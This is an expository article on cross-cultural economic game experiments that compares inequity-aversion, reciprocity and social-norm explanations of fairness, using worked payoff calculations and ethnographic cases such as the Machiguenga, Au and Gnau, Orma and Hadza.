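# Fairness and cooperation across cultures and settings: when cooperating is fair and when it can be exploited

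## The games used to measure fairness, and what self-interest predicts

Much of what researchers know about fairness across cultures comes from a few simple games. People usually play them once, for real money, and never learn who their partner was. In the best known game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing.

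The offers people refuse vary widely between societies. Among the Machiguenga, who farm forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon, the most common offer was 15% of the sum, and only one person in the whole experiment refused an offer. University students refuse an offer of 20% about half the time. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea also refuse some small offers, but they were almost as ready to refuse offers of more than half. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) ran these games in fifteen small-scale societies. In *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, they suggest that the Au and Gnau refuse large offers because a large gift that nobody asked for puts the receiver in the giver's debt, and the giver may demand repayment at a bad time.

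Behaviour in these games is usually compared with what Henrich and colleagues call the selfishness axiom, the assumption that people maximise their own material gain and expect everyone else to do the same. The expectation about others matters as much as the self-interest, as the ultimatum game shows.

### Dividing a sum: the ultimatum and dictator games

In the ultimatum game, the proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the responder, who knows the size of the sum, accepts or rejects the offer. Henrich (2000), reporting the first Machiguenga experiment, works out what selfish players would do with 20 dollars divided in one-dollar units. A responder who cares only about money accepts an offer of 1 dollar, because the alternative is nothing. The proposer foresees this, offers 1 dollar and keeps 19. The prediction fails if a selfish proposer suspects that the responder is not selfish,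 because a low offer then risks rejection.

Not all economists accept that self-interest predicts a split of 19 and 1. Ken Binmore, a game theorist at University College London, objected in a commentary printed with the study by Henrich and colleagues that any division can be a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that neither player gains by changing plan alone. For example, if the responder plans to refuse anything under 8 dollars, the proposer does best by offering exactly 8, because a lower offer would be refused and a higher one would give money away. The responder does best by accepting, because refusing would forfeit the 8 dollars. Predicting 19 and 1 requires the stronger assumption, called subgame perfection, that the responder would never carry out a costly refusal once a low offer has been made.

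Binmore's point is correct, so a middling offer is weak evidence against self-interest. An actual refusal is stronger evidence, because a person who turns down 3 dollars from a stranger in a game that ends there is 3 dollars worse off under any notion of equilibrium.

The dictator game removes the second player's option to refuse. One player, the dictator, divides a sum and the other gets whatever is left, so a purely selfish dictator would leave nothing. Researchers like to run it alongside the ultimatum game because a Proposer may offer 40% out of decency or out of fear of rejection, while a dictator has no rejection to fear. The comparison is rough, though. Henrich and colleagues point out that dictator results vary a good deal with the wording and set-up of the experiment, since nothing in the game itself determines how much to give.

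### Paying into a common fund: the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma

The other two games are about contributing. In a public goods game each member of a group decides how much of their own money to put into a common fund, the experimenter multiplies the fund, and all members share it equally whether they paid in or not. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, used groups of four. Each member started with 20 tokens, and every token in the fund paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A member's earnings are therefore

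20 − (own contribution) + 0.4 × (everyone's contributions together).

A player who contributes a token gets back 0.4, losing 0.6 no matter what the others do, while the group receives a total of 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The selfishness axiom predicts that all four players keep all 20 of their tokens and earn 20 each. If they all contributed everything, each would earn 0.4 × 80 = 32.

Suppose that each member either contributes all 20 tokens or keeps them all. The rest is arithmetic:

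| Full contributors | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

In the row with three contributors, the free rider keeps 20 tokens and collects 24 from the fund, ending with 44, while the contributors end with 24 each. By keeping the tokens, the free rider gained 12 and cost the others 8 each, or 24 in total, twice the free rider's gain.

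Roughly, a member is exploited when they end up below their fair point while someone else gets more than a fair share. An agent's fair point is the division that agent regards as fair in a given bargain. For a member who thinks everyone should contribute alike, the fair point here is 32 each. If one member free rides, this contributor gets only 24, while the free rider gets more than a fair share, so the contributor is exploited. If nobody contributes, everyone gets only 20, but no one is exploited because no one gets more than a fair share. An exploited contributor can therefore still do better than they would with no cooperation. Only with a second free rider do the remaining contributors fall below 20, to 16.

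Whether a case counts as exploitation also depends on what division one considers fair to begin with. A contributor who knew that the free rider was destitute might think it fair for the free rider to get 44 and the contributor 24. In the experiments, people mostly seem to mind such differences. Herrmann and colleagues think that players pay to punish free riders partly because they feel exploited, though this is an interpretation of the punishment and can't be inferred from the payoffs.

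The prisoner's dilemma is the same conflict with only two players and two choices. Suppose each player has 10 tokens and either contributes them all (cooperates) or keeps them all (defects), and each token contributed pays 0.8 to both players. If both cooperate, each earns 16. If both defect, each keeps 10. If only one defects, the defector earns 18 and the cooperator 8. Defecting earns more whether the other player cooperates (18 over 16) or defects (10 over 8), so the selfishness axiom predicts that both will defect and end up with 10 instead of 16. More generally, a player does best by defecting alone, while the pair does best when both cooperate (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021, *Economic Games*). Unlike the ultimatum game, this game has only one Nash equilibrium, which is why Binmore considers it the better test of whether people play for money.

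### What university students do

Until the late 1990s, nearly all the players in these experiments were students, and their results became the benchmark for other groups. Henrich and colleagues report that students in the ultimatum game offer on average between 40% and 45% of the sum, and that the most common offer is nearly always half. Responders reject offers of 20% about half the time. In the dictator game, mean gifts usually fall between 20% and 30%, and the most common gift is nothing. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of offers, which is broadly consistent with the student figures.

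Students who play a public goods game once contribute on average between 40% and 60% of the money they are given, though most contribute either everything or nothing. When the same group plays repeatedly, contributions fall towards zero.

Experimenters have raised the stakes in the ultimatum game, in some cases to three months' income, to test whether people are generous only because the sums are small. The basic pattern held, and American responders were still willing to reject offers of around 20% of $400. Sources disagree about the smaller effects of raising the stakes. Henrich and colleagues report that Proposers offer slightly more when stakes are high, whereas Oosterbeek and colleagues find that they offer a smaller share of larger sums and that responders reject less often.

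Proposers' offers are less of a departure from selfishness than they appear. If responders reject a 20% offer half the time, a Proposer who makes it can expect to keep half of 80%, or 40%, while an even split that everyone accepts leaves 50%. Even a Proposer with no interest in fairness should therefore offer students well above the minimum, and researchers have usually read the student data as showing offers close to the amount that would earn the Proposer the most. Henrich and colleagues re-examined one set of results, from Pittsburgh, and concluded that the offers were higher than that amount. However, when they resampled the data a thousand times, about 14% of the samples gave the opposite result, so their check is not decisive.

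Responders who give up money and dictators who give it away are harder to explain this way. Experiments with students may even understate how much dictators give. Among adults outside universities in industrial societies, mean dictator gifts range from 40% to 50%, and the most common gift is half.

### Two meanings of "individual rationality"

Writers on these games often say that a fair player is not "individually rational", which can mean two very different things. It can mean that a player maximises their own material gain. In bargaining theory it usually has the much weaker meaning that a player refuses any deal worth less than the disagreement payoff, which is what each side gets without an agreement.

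In bargaining theory, individual rationality requires only that players accept no less than their disagreement payoff, which is what they get if no deal is reached. In the ultimatum game that payoff is zero, so a responder who turns down 3 dollars out of 20 satisfies the rule but fails to maximise. The rule hardly predicts anything here, since every possible division satisfies it. Similarly, if players in the public goods example get 20 tokens each without cooperation, the exploited contributor with 24 has more than the disagreement payoff, but could have had 36 by keeping the tokens as well. Below, "individual rationality" means only maximising one's own material gain.

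Game theorists fairly object even to this usage. In game theory, as Thielmann and colleagues explain, a player is rational if they can rank the possible outcomes and act on the ranking, which may put a stranger's welfare above their own money. Binmore also objects that economic theory requires only consistency, and that whether people maximise income is a matter for experiment. The games therefore test the selfishness axiom, but they barely test rationality in this wider sense.

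### What people do, what they think fair, and what is fair

Players' choices in these games are poor evidence of what they think is fair. A proposer may offer half because a refusal would leave them with nothing. A dictator may keep everything and still think that unfair, and a responder may accept 15% only because some money is better than none.

Researchers need separate evidence of people's beliefs about fairness. These include views about what is right, expectations about what others will do, and expectations about what others will approve of. Many researchers define a social norm as a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it and to think they should too. Goerges and Nosenzo argue in *Measuring social norms in economics* that researchers have to measure norms directly, since otherwise they cannot tell how much of people's behaviour the norms explain. If researchers infer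 a norm from people's choices and then use it to explain those same choices, no result could show the explanation to be wrong.

Whether a division *is* fair is a moral question, and neither kind of evidence settles it. If every proposer in a village offered 15% and every responder sincerely thought that was right, one could still ask whether it was, and more rounds of the game would not answer the question. The experiments do bear on the answer indirectly, since they show what people give up by holding to a standard and whether others will go along with it.

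### Three explanations

Researchers have offered three main accounts of why people depart from the selfishness axiom.

- People share a concern for what others receive or intend, as well as for their own gain, and they act on it even towards strangers.
- Each society teaches its members rules for sharing and contributing, and players bring those rules with them into the game.
- Fair dealing pays among people who will meet again, and players in a one-off game carry on with habits that serve them well outside it.

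Fehr and Charness (2025) review the evidence for the first account in *Social Preferences*. They conclude that a large majority of people have some concern of this kind and that only a minority are purely self-interested. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) develop the second account and attribute differences between players to how strongly each feels bound by norms. The third account is Binmore's.

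The accounts overlap more than their advocates tend to admit. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, mention the argument that following a norm could be modeled as just another preference that takes account of others' welfare. A norm may also survive because it benefits those who follow it, and people may come to want for its own sake what they were first taught to do as children. An even split in a single game is consistent with all three accounts.

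Explanations of how people play these games differ on questions that take more than one game, or more than one place, to answer. Does a person who is generous in the dictator game also contribute to a common fund, as a stable preference would imply, or do people follow a different local rule in each game? If the payoffs stay fixed and only the players' expectations of one another change, does behaviour change too? Do people stop giving once experience has taught them that nobody can pay them back? Why would anyone spend money to punish a person who contributed more than they did?

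## The view that fairness is a preference people share

Economists who explain fair play by social preferences think that people everywhere share a motive other than money, and that its strength varies between societies. On this view, a Machiguenga farmer who accepts an offer of 15% and a student who turns down 20% both dislike getting less than their partner, but the student dislikes it more.

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, gave this idea its best-known form. They wanted to explain why people share fairly equally in the ultimatum game but accept very unequal deals in competitive markets, and why cooperation in public goods games collapses unless players can punish each other. They proposed that some people dislike inequality, others are purely selfish, and the rules of the game determine which group sets the outcome.

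### The Fehr–Schmidt model

Suppose one player gets x and the other gets y. The first player's utility is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

For each dollar of difference, alpha (α) is how much the player dislikes having less than the other, and beta (β) is how much the player dislikes having more. A selfish player has zero for both. Someone with α = 1 and β = 0.25 values getting $3 when the other gets $7 at 3 − 4 = −1, which is worse than nothing, and values the reverse split at 7 − 1 = 6.

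Fehr and Schmidt assume that nobody minds being ahead more than being behind (β ≤ α), and that β lies between 0 and 1. A player with β = 0.5 who is ahead doesn't care whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other player. A player with β = 1 would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 would pay a dollar to reduce a better-off player's payoff by $1.25.

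The formula also treats an equal split as the fair outcome. Fehr and Schmidt defend this for the laboratory, where participants arrive as equals and get their roles by chance. They accept that elsewhere, whom people compare themselves with and what they regard as fair are empirical questions.

### What responders, proposers and dictators should do

Let the sum be 1 and the offer s be less than half. A responder who accepts gets s and falls behind by 1 − 2s, while refusing has a utility of zero. Accepting is therefore at least as good when

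s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which rearranges to s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

The smallest acceptable share is 25% for α = 0.5, 33% for α = 1 and 40% for α = 2. It never reaches half, so everyone accepts an even split. If about half of students refuse 20%, then about half have an α above one third. A Machiguenga responder who accepts 15% has an α of at most 0.21.

The same reasoning works for larger groups. De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, in *Fairness in multi-agent systems*, apply it to software agents that have to deal with people. If three parties divide a sum and the party offered the least has α = 0.6, it will refuse any share under about 16%.

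A proposer's offer depends on β. Each dollar given away costs the proposer a dollar but narrows the gap between the two players by two dollars, so a proposer with β above 0.5 offers half. A proposer with β below 0.5 wants to keep as much as the responder will allow. To work out what such a proposer would offer a stranger, Fehr and Schmidt assumed a mix of responders that roughly matches the ultimatum game results. The last column below shows the calculated average earnings of a selfish proposer who offers exactly the share in that row.

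| Responder's α | Smallest share accepted | Proportion of responders | Selfish proposer's average take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost nothing | 30% | about 30% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| 1 | 33% | 30% | 60% |
| 4 | 44% | 10% | 56% |

A selfish proposer therefore does best by offering a third. One with β = 0.25 offers 44%, and only those above 0.5 offer half.

Under the model, dictators with β above 0.5 give half and everyone else gives nothing. But in one American experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 20% of dictators gave nothing, 20% gave half, and the other 60% gave an amount in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that this prediction fails and suggest that the dislike of being ahead may grow faster as the gap widens, in which case a dictator would give until the remaining gap was tolerable. That would fix the prediction, although they proposed it after seeing the data.

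### How the same people can look fair in one game and selfish in another

The best argument for the model is that it covers several games with one set of assumptions. Alvin Roth and colleagues ran a market game in the United States, Slovenia, Israel and Japan in which nine proposers competed to make a deal with one responder, who could accept only the highest offer. In all four countries, the responder was getting everything within about six rounds. Disliking inequality doesn't help a proposer in this game, because a rival will outbid any moderate offer and the loser will end up behind anyway. The model predicts this outcome for any values of α and β, so it can accommodate similar market behavior in the four countries even though responders in the ultimatum game refused more often in Slovenia and the United States than in Japan and Israel. Pure self-interest also predicts the market result,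 but it doesn't predict the refusals.

In the public goods game, a player contributes nothing if the return on a token plus β, their dislike of earning more than others, is less than 1. When each token pays back 0.4, only players with β of at least 0.6 might contribute. One free rider in a group of four is enough to stop them, because contributing would leave them with less than the free rider. Fehr and Schmidt collected experiments with 1,042 players and found that 73% contributed nothing in the final round.

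When players can punish each other, those who hate being behind will pay to cut a free rider's earnings to the level of their own, and selfish players who expect this contribute to avoid it. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, roughly 80% of players contributed everything in the final round when they could punish. Fehr and Schmidt call the people who make this possible "conditionally cooperative enforcers". They calculate that 61% of randomly drawn groups of four would contain enough of them, sometimes just one, to sustain full cooperation.

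Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, two economists, call a similar disposition strong reciprocity. A strong reciprocator cooperates with people who cooperate and punishes those who don't, even when doing so leaves them worse off and they can expect no later benefit. The last condition distinguishes strong reciprocators from selfish people, who may also reward cooperation and punish defection when they expect to meet again.

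The 61% figure is less solid than it looks because it depends on the exact β assigned to proposers who offer half. Their offers show only that β is above 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt gave them 0.6, which is exactly the minimum an enforcer needs when a token pays back 0.4. If they had chosen 0.55, the ultimatum predictions would be the same, but nobody would qualify as an enforcer. The calculation also assumes that the people who most dislike being behind are the same people who most dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt call their test crude and propose a harder one, which would estimate a person's α and β in one game and use them to predict what that person does in another.

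### Offers of more than half

Fehr and Schmidt's model cannot explain why some Au and Gnau responders refused offers of more than half. If s is more than half, accepting is worth s − β(2s − 1), so refusing is better only if β is greater than s/(2s − 1). That threshold is 3 for an offer of 60%, 1.33 for 80%, and 1 for the entire sum. Fehr and Schmidt keep β below 1, so no responder in their model refuses such an offer.

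Removing the upper limit on β would do little to explain these refusals. A person with a β above 3 would destroy their own money whenever they were ahead of someone, and would be even more willing to refuse an offer of 80% than one of 60%. People probably refuse for some other reason, such as the fear of owing a debt.

### Whether intentions matter

In the Fehr–Schmidt model, people care only about final payoffs. Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels proposed another outcome-based model, in which people compare their own payoff with the group's average. Fehr and Schmidt, whose model is a rival to this one, object that it cannot explain why cooperators punish free riders in particular, because a contributor who is below the average could close the gap just as well by punishing another contributor.

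In *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, Rabin (1993) assumes that people want to be kind to those who are kind to them and to hurt those who hurt them. A player judges a partner's kindness by comparing the payoff they receive with the range of payoffs the partner could have left them, ignoring wasteful options. A payoff above the midpoint is kind and one below it is unkind. The player's utility is their own payoff plus the product of the two players' kindness to each other, so returning kindness or unkindness adds to utility.

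In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 16 tokens each, while a lone defector gets 18 and leaves the cooperator 8. If both players expect cooperation, the partner is giving the player 16 when they could have given 8. The midpoint is 12, so the partner's kindness is (16 − 12)/8 = 0.5. Returning that kindness adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the player's utility, while defecting subtracts 0.25. Cooperating therefore gains the player 0.5 units of utility from fairness but loses them the 2 extra tokens from defecting. The player cooperates if a token is worth less than 0.25 units of utility, and otherwise defects. If the player expects defection, they defect at any stakes.

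Rabin shows that this holds more generally. When the stakes are small, players roughly either help each other as much as they can or hurt each other as much as they can. When the stakes are large, they play much as selfish people would. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, by contrast, the smallest acceptable offer is the same percentage of any sum. The evidence on stakes doesn't fully fit either model, since responders refuse less often when the sums are larger, but some still refuse.

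Rabin's model covers only two players. Fehr and Schmidt point out that when one player moves first, the model allows the second to cooperate even after the first defects, which people almost never do.

Experimenters can separate intentions from outcomes by keeping the offer the same and changing how it came about. Sally Blount had responders consider offers from a proposer and offers from a random device. They held out for more when a person had chosen the offer, which they would not do if only outcomes mattered, though some also refused unequal offers from the device. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) varied what else the proposer could have offered, and found that how often responders refused the same offer depended on the alternatives. Falk and Fischbacher explain in *A theory of reciprocity* that responders refused more often when the proposer had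 passed over a friendlier option, and add that most people still reciprocate to some extent when no intention is involved.

These results count against models based on outcomes alone, but they don't show that outcomes are irrelevant. Fehr and Schmidt reply that α and β can reflect concern about intentions as well as dislike of inequality, and that they should stay constant as long as the offers come from people. This keeps the formula but makes α harder to interpret, because α then partly measures how a person reads the situation. A difference in α between two societies might only mean that their members read the same offer differently. Fehr and Schmidt also mention two studies by Bolton and colleagues that found no effect of intentions.

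### How children come to refuse unequal shares

If people share a dislike of inequality, it should appear in children from very different places. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. The children in each pair sat facing each other while an experimenter laid out treats for both. One child could accept the division or refuse it, which left both with nothing. Some divisions gave each child one treat. Others gave the deciding child one and the other child four, or the reverse.

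Children in all seven societies came to refuse one treat when the other child would get four. They did so by age 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada, but not until about 10 in a Maya village in Mexico. Children in only three of the societies, the United States, Canada and Uganda, also came to refuse four treats when the other child would get one, and this happened several years later.

The Fehr–Schmidt formula helps explain the gap, if treats count like money. Refusing the smaller share requires only 1 − 3α < 0, or an α above one third. Refusing the larger share requires 4 − 3β < 0, or a β above 1.33, which is more than the model allows. The results from the seven societies are therefore evidence that people widely share a dislike of having less, but not a dislike of having more. The model also has trouble explaining why some children refused the larger share, even in Boston.

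Even the dislike of having less may not be a concern for fairness. A child who refuses one treat also deprives the other child of four, so Blake and colleagues consider whether children are protecting their status against a rival. Most of the Maya children already knew each other, so the researchers suggest they may have felt less envy or competition. The researchers also suggest that children who refuse to get more than another child have absorbed a local norm of equality or want a reputation as good partners. The Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, which might explain why Ugandan children resembled North American ones. A dislike of having more could still appear in adulthood, and the researchers tested no foragers or herders.

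In *Time pressure increases children's aversion to advantageous inequity*, Corbit (2024) had Canadian children aged 4 to 10 accept or refuse unequal shares, either as quickly as possible or after a ten-second wait. Refusals of the larger share rose more steeply with age under time pressure, which had no significant effect on refusals of the smaller share. If older children were suppressing a selfish impulse, hurrying should have made them refuse the larger share less often. The result fits a real preference for fairness, but it also fits a rule that children have practised until it became automatic.

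Researchers have also looked for the dislike of having less in other animals. In a 2003 experiment, capuchin monkeys became less willing to trade tokens for cucumber when a neighbour got grapes, and many people took this as a sign that the dislike is older than humans. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, pooled the original data from 23 such studies, with 60,430 observations of 18 species. They found no evidence that animals refuse food because a partner gets something better. An animal might instead refuse because it had seen better food and was disappointed. The analysis covers only tasks in which animals accept or refuse a reward, but it weakens the case for tracing the human preference to a common ancestor with monkeys.

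Children's refusals also depend on who the other player is. Wang (2025), in *The Altruism Prioritization Engine*, told some 10- to 12-year-olds in Sichuan, China, that the proposers in an ultimatum game lived in extreme poverty. These children accepted low offers more often, and refused generous ones more often, than children who heard about pupils at an urban school. They also gave more as dictators. Wang interprets this as altruism, which makes sense for accepting low offers and giving more, but is a strange explanation for refusing generous offers, since a refusal also takes away the few coins the poor child had kept. Perhaps the children felt it was wrong to profit from someone so poor. Either way, they no longer treated an equal split as fair, and a model that measures every division against equality would have to treat this as a change in α and β.

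## The view that fairness is a norm each society teaches

Many anthropologists who study these games think people grow up with local rules about who owes what to whom, and bring those rules into the game. They doubt that people everywhere share one standard of fairness and differ only in how strongly they feel about it. On this view, a Machiguenga farmer who accepts 15% may see nothing unfair in the offer.

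Henrich (2000), in *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?*, came to this view after comparing the Machiguenga with graduate students in Los Angeles. He ran both experiments himself, with nearly identical instructions and stakes of about 2.3 days' pay. The students offered 48% on average and the Machiguenga 26%. In interviews, students said they would refuse unfair offers, usually meaning less than 25%. Several Machiguenga said they would accept any money, and they seemed to think it was just bad luck to be the responder. The few Machiguenga who offered half called it fair, although they were sure others would accept less. These few had all had an unusual amount of contact with Westerners, especially missionaries.

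### What makes a rule a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has given an influential definition of a social norm. A rule for some kind of situation is a norm in a group if enough members know the rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

1. They believe that enough other people follow it in that kind of situation.
2. They believe that enough other people think they should follow it, and may punish them if they don't.

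Suppose a herder's village is collecting money for a school. He pays because he expects most households to pay and believes his neighbours think he should too. If he found out that hardly anyone was paying, or that nobody expected money from a man with three cows, he would keep his money and not feel he had done wrong.

The herder's willingness to pay depends on what he believes about his neighbours. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, people care about the final payoffs, whatever others approve of. Both accounts predict that people will stop contributing once others free ride, so that familiar result doesn't show which account is right. Their predictions differ when people's views of what is acceptable change but the payoffs stay the same.

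Under Bicchieri's definition, a norm can also exist without anyone following it, if everyone would be willing to follow it but nobody expects the others to. A habit that everyone shares need not be a norm, such as carrying an umbrella when it rains, which people don't think they owe to each other.

### Why neighbouring groups keep different rules

If people contribute only when they expect others to, a village where everyone contributes can stay that way, and so can a village where nobody does, because in both villages people's expectations turn out to be right.

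Punishment can make a rule more stable. In the four-person public goods game described earlier, a player who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12. If each of the other three fines a free rider 5 tokens, the free rider loses 15 and would have done better to contribute. If only one does, the free rider still comes out 7 tokens ahead. A selfish newcomer should therefore contribute in a group where everyone fines free riders and keep the tokens in a group where nobody does. The same fines could enforce a rule to contribute exactly half, or even one against contributing too much. Fining usually costs the punisher something, though, so people also need a reason to punish, such as a rule that they should.

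Henrich and colleagues argue that as humans spread across the world, groups settled into different stable arrangements, and children had to be able to learn whichever one they were born into. Experiments show some of this learning. Children copy others' generous or selfish behavior without being rewarded for it, and the effect can last for months. They also judge and punish others by the standards they have learned. Henrich and colleagues think that people come to value such rules for their own sake as well.

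Even on this view, societies have much in common. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* describes a broad consensus that every human culture has norms. Most societies have norms that favour sharing and helping, but they differ widely in how much help they expect and from whom.

Some groups that live side by side share differently, although they might be expected to become alike if people learn norms from those around them. In Conambo, Ecuador, the Achuar and Quichua often intermarry, yet Achuar proposers offered 43% on average and Quichua proposers 25%. The experimenter paired the players at random, so both groups faced the same risk of refusal. In Chile, Mapuche farmers and their non-Mapuche neighbours have lived together for more than a century, but the Mapuche put about 33% of their money into a common fund and their neighbours put in 58%. That comparison involved only 12 people on each side, so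 the difference could be due to chance.

Other groups play alike despite their differences. The Torguud Mongols and the Kazakhs have very different histories and cultures but made similar offers. The Au and Gnau don't understand each other's languages, yet both refused generous offers. The theory allows for all these results, but it doesn't predict which neighbours will differ.

The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, often move between camps. Proposers in the largest camp offered 40% on average, compared with 27% in the smaller ones. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* cites a later study that followed Hadza from camp to camp and found that camps continued to differ in how much people contributed. The paper's own experiment tested whether people adjust quickly to wherever they are by showing children a slideshow about an unfamiliar neighbourhood,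 with nothing in it about giving. The norms that children inferred for the neighbourhood still predicted how they behaved in that setting, and the change did not carry over to other settings. If adults adjust in the same way, groups could stay different even while their members come and go.

### Games that resemble daily life

The most vivid evidence for the norm view comes from places where people played the games much as they share and cooperate in ordinary life.

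The Machiguenga have little practice in sharing outside the family. Each family produces its own food, and cooperation between families is almost unknown apart from occasional fishing with poison. Until recently the Machiguenga didn't have personal names, presumably because they seldom needed to refer to anyone who wasn't a relative. In a public goods game they contributed 22% on average, and nobody contributed everything. Michigan students, given the same instructions by the same experimenters, contributed 43%.

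In Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling community, 63% of proposers offered half and most of the others offered more. When a crew brings in a large catch there, a designated person divides it into set portions for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others, including people who had no part in the hunt. The sum in the game was worth ten days' wages, so dividing it may have felt like sharing out a whale. The experimenter showed responders made-up offers of 10% to 50% instead of the real ones, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted offers above half.

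The Aché of Paraguay and the Hadza both share meat, but the Aché do so more willingly. A successful Aché hunter gives up his own share, and hunters often leave their prey outside the camp for others to find, to avoid seeming boastful. In the ultimatum game, about 95% of Aché proposers offered 40% or more, and nobody refused an offer. The Hadza complain about sharing, and some hunters wait until dark to sneak meat into their shelters. They share because they fear gossip and ostracism. Their offers averaged 33%, and responders refused about a quarter of them. In the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse, the Hadza gave only 20%. The Aché result is less convincing than it looks, because the experimenter had explained the game by comparing it to how the Aché divide the fat of hunted animals.

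The Au and Gnau turned down 18 of 55 offers, including both generous and small ones. In their villages, as elsewhere in Melanesia, accepting a large gift creates a debt. The receiver ranks below the giver until he repays it, and the giver may want something unwelcome in return, such as a political alliance, so people often refuse very large gifts. Henrich and colleagues suspect that people in many societies dislike excessive generosity, and that the Au and Gnau may be unusual mainly because their proposers make such large offers.

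The debt explanation is plausible but incomplete. The players were anonymous, so no proposer could have collected on a debt. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2004), in *Overview and Synthesis*, prefer anonymous one-off games because such games separate what people value for its own sake from what they do to protect a reputation or earn a favour. The responders must therefore have brought their unease about large gifts into the game from everyday life. Fear of debt also can't explain why they refused small offers. They may have had another rule for those, or simply disliked getting less than the proposer.

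When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger introduced the public goods game to the Orma, cattle herders in Kenya, they recognised it as a *harambee*, a village collection for something like a road or a school, and began calling it "the harambee game". They contributed 58% on average. In a real harambee, richer households are supposed to give more, and richer players did contribute more to the fund. But they didn't offer more in the ultimatum game, which the Orma hadn't compared to a harambee. This suggests that players looked for a familiar situation and followed its rule, because general generosity should have shown up in both games.

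The Orma result could still be due to chance. Researchers looked for an effect of wealth in 12 sets of data from the various societies and found one only among the Orma, in a sample of 24 players. If wealth had no effect anywhere, 12 independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one positive result about 46% of the time. However, the Orma result came from a game in which the players had a rule about wealth, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

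### Whether a norm can explain any result

Critics of the norm view object that a norm is too easy to find after seeing the results. If the results had been reversed, someone could have explained the Aché's low offers by saying that their norm of sharing meat doesn't apply to money, and the Hadza's high offers by pointing to how widely they share food.

Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, try to avoid this by measuring the norm first and then using it to predict what other people will do. They had 199 people at three American universities rate every choice open to a dictator, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Raters could earn an extra $5 or $10 if their rating of one randomly chosen action matched the most common rating in their session. This gave them a reason to guess what others would consider appropriate rather than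 give their own opinion.

Some rated a standard dictator game, in which the dictator starts with $10 and the other player with nothing. Others rated a "bully" version, in which both start with $5 and the dictator can give or take up to $5. The two versions allow exactly the same final divisions. Krupka and Weber scored the ratings from −1 for very inappropriate to 1 for very appropriate. These are some of the averages:

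| Dictator's money, other player's money | Standard version | Bully version |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| $4, $6 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| $0, $10 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Raters thought it worse to take money than to withhold it, even when both players ended up with the same amounts. In the standard version, 43% thought giving away all $10 was very appropriate, but 26% thought it was very inappropriate, so the Au and Gnau may not be so unusual in their wariness of large gifts.

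Krupka and Weber then assume that a person's utility from an action a is

u(a) = V(money from a) + γ × N(a)

Here V is the value of the money, N(a) is the action's average rating, and gamma (γ) is how much the person cares about following norms. Suppose each dollar is worth one unit and γ is 2.8. In the standard version, taking everything is worth 10 − 2.8 × 0.80 = 7.76 and an equal split is worth 5 + 2.8 × 0.87 = 7.44, so this person takes everything. In the bully version, taking everything is worth 7.48 and an equal split is worth 7.60, so the same person splits the money equally. A model in which people care only about final payoffs, such as Fehr and Schmidt's, predicts the same choice in both versions.

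Krupka and Weber used the ratings to predict that more dictators would split the money equally in the bully version, and that those who didn't would be more likely to take everything. They tested this on a separate group of students who played for real money. They also collected ratings for several earlier dictator experiments by other researchers. They report that differences in the norms explain almost all of the changes in behaviour, and that people were consistently willing to give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate rather than inappropriate.

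This largely answers the charge of circularity for these games, because the ratings came from people who never played them, and those ratings could have predicted the wrong behaviour. The ratings also don't seem to depend on self-interest. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, collected them separately from dictators, recipients and uninvolved people, and found that they were much the same. But the method measures only what people think others approve of, not what they expect others to do, which is the other half of Bicchieri's definition. The model also relies on a stable preference, γ, though for following norms rather than for equality.

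### When children start to follow their own society's norm

The ratings came from American universities, so they can't explain why societies differ. To explain that, researchers need to measure norms in several societies and compare them with how people there behave. House and colleagues (2020), in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, did this in eight societies. Participants in a dictator game chose between a generous option and a selfish one. Adults also watched two videos, one describing the generous option as right and good and the other describing the selfish option that way, and were asked which was most correct. Adults chose the generous option more often in communities where most people favoured the generous video, according to *Choose the generous reward* (2019), an Arizona State University article about the study.

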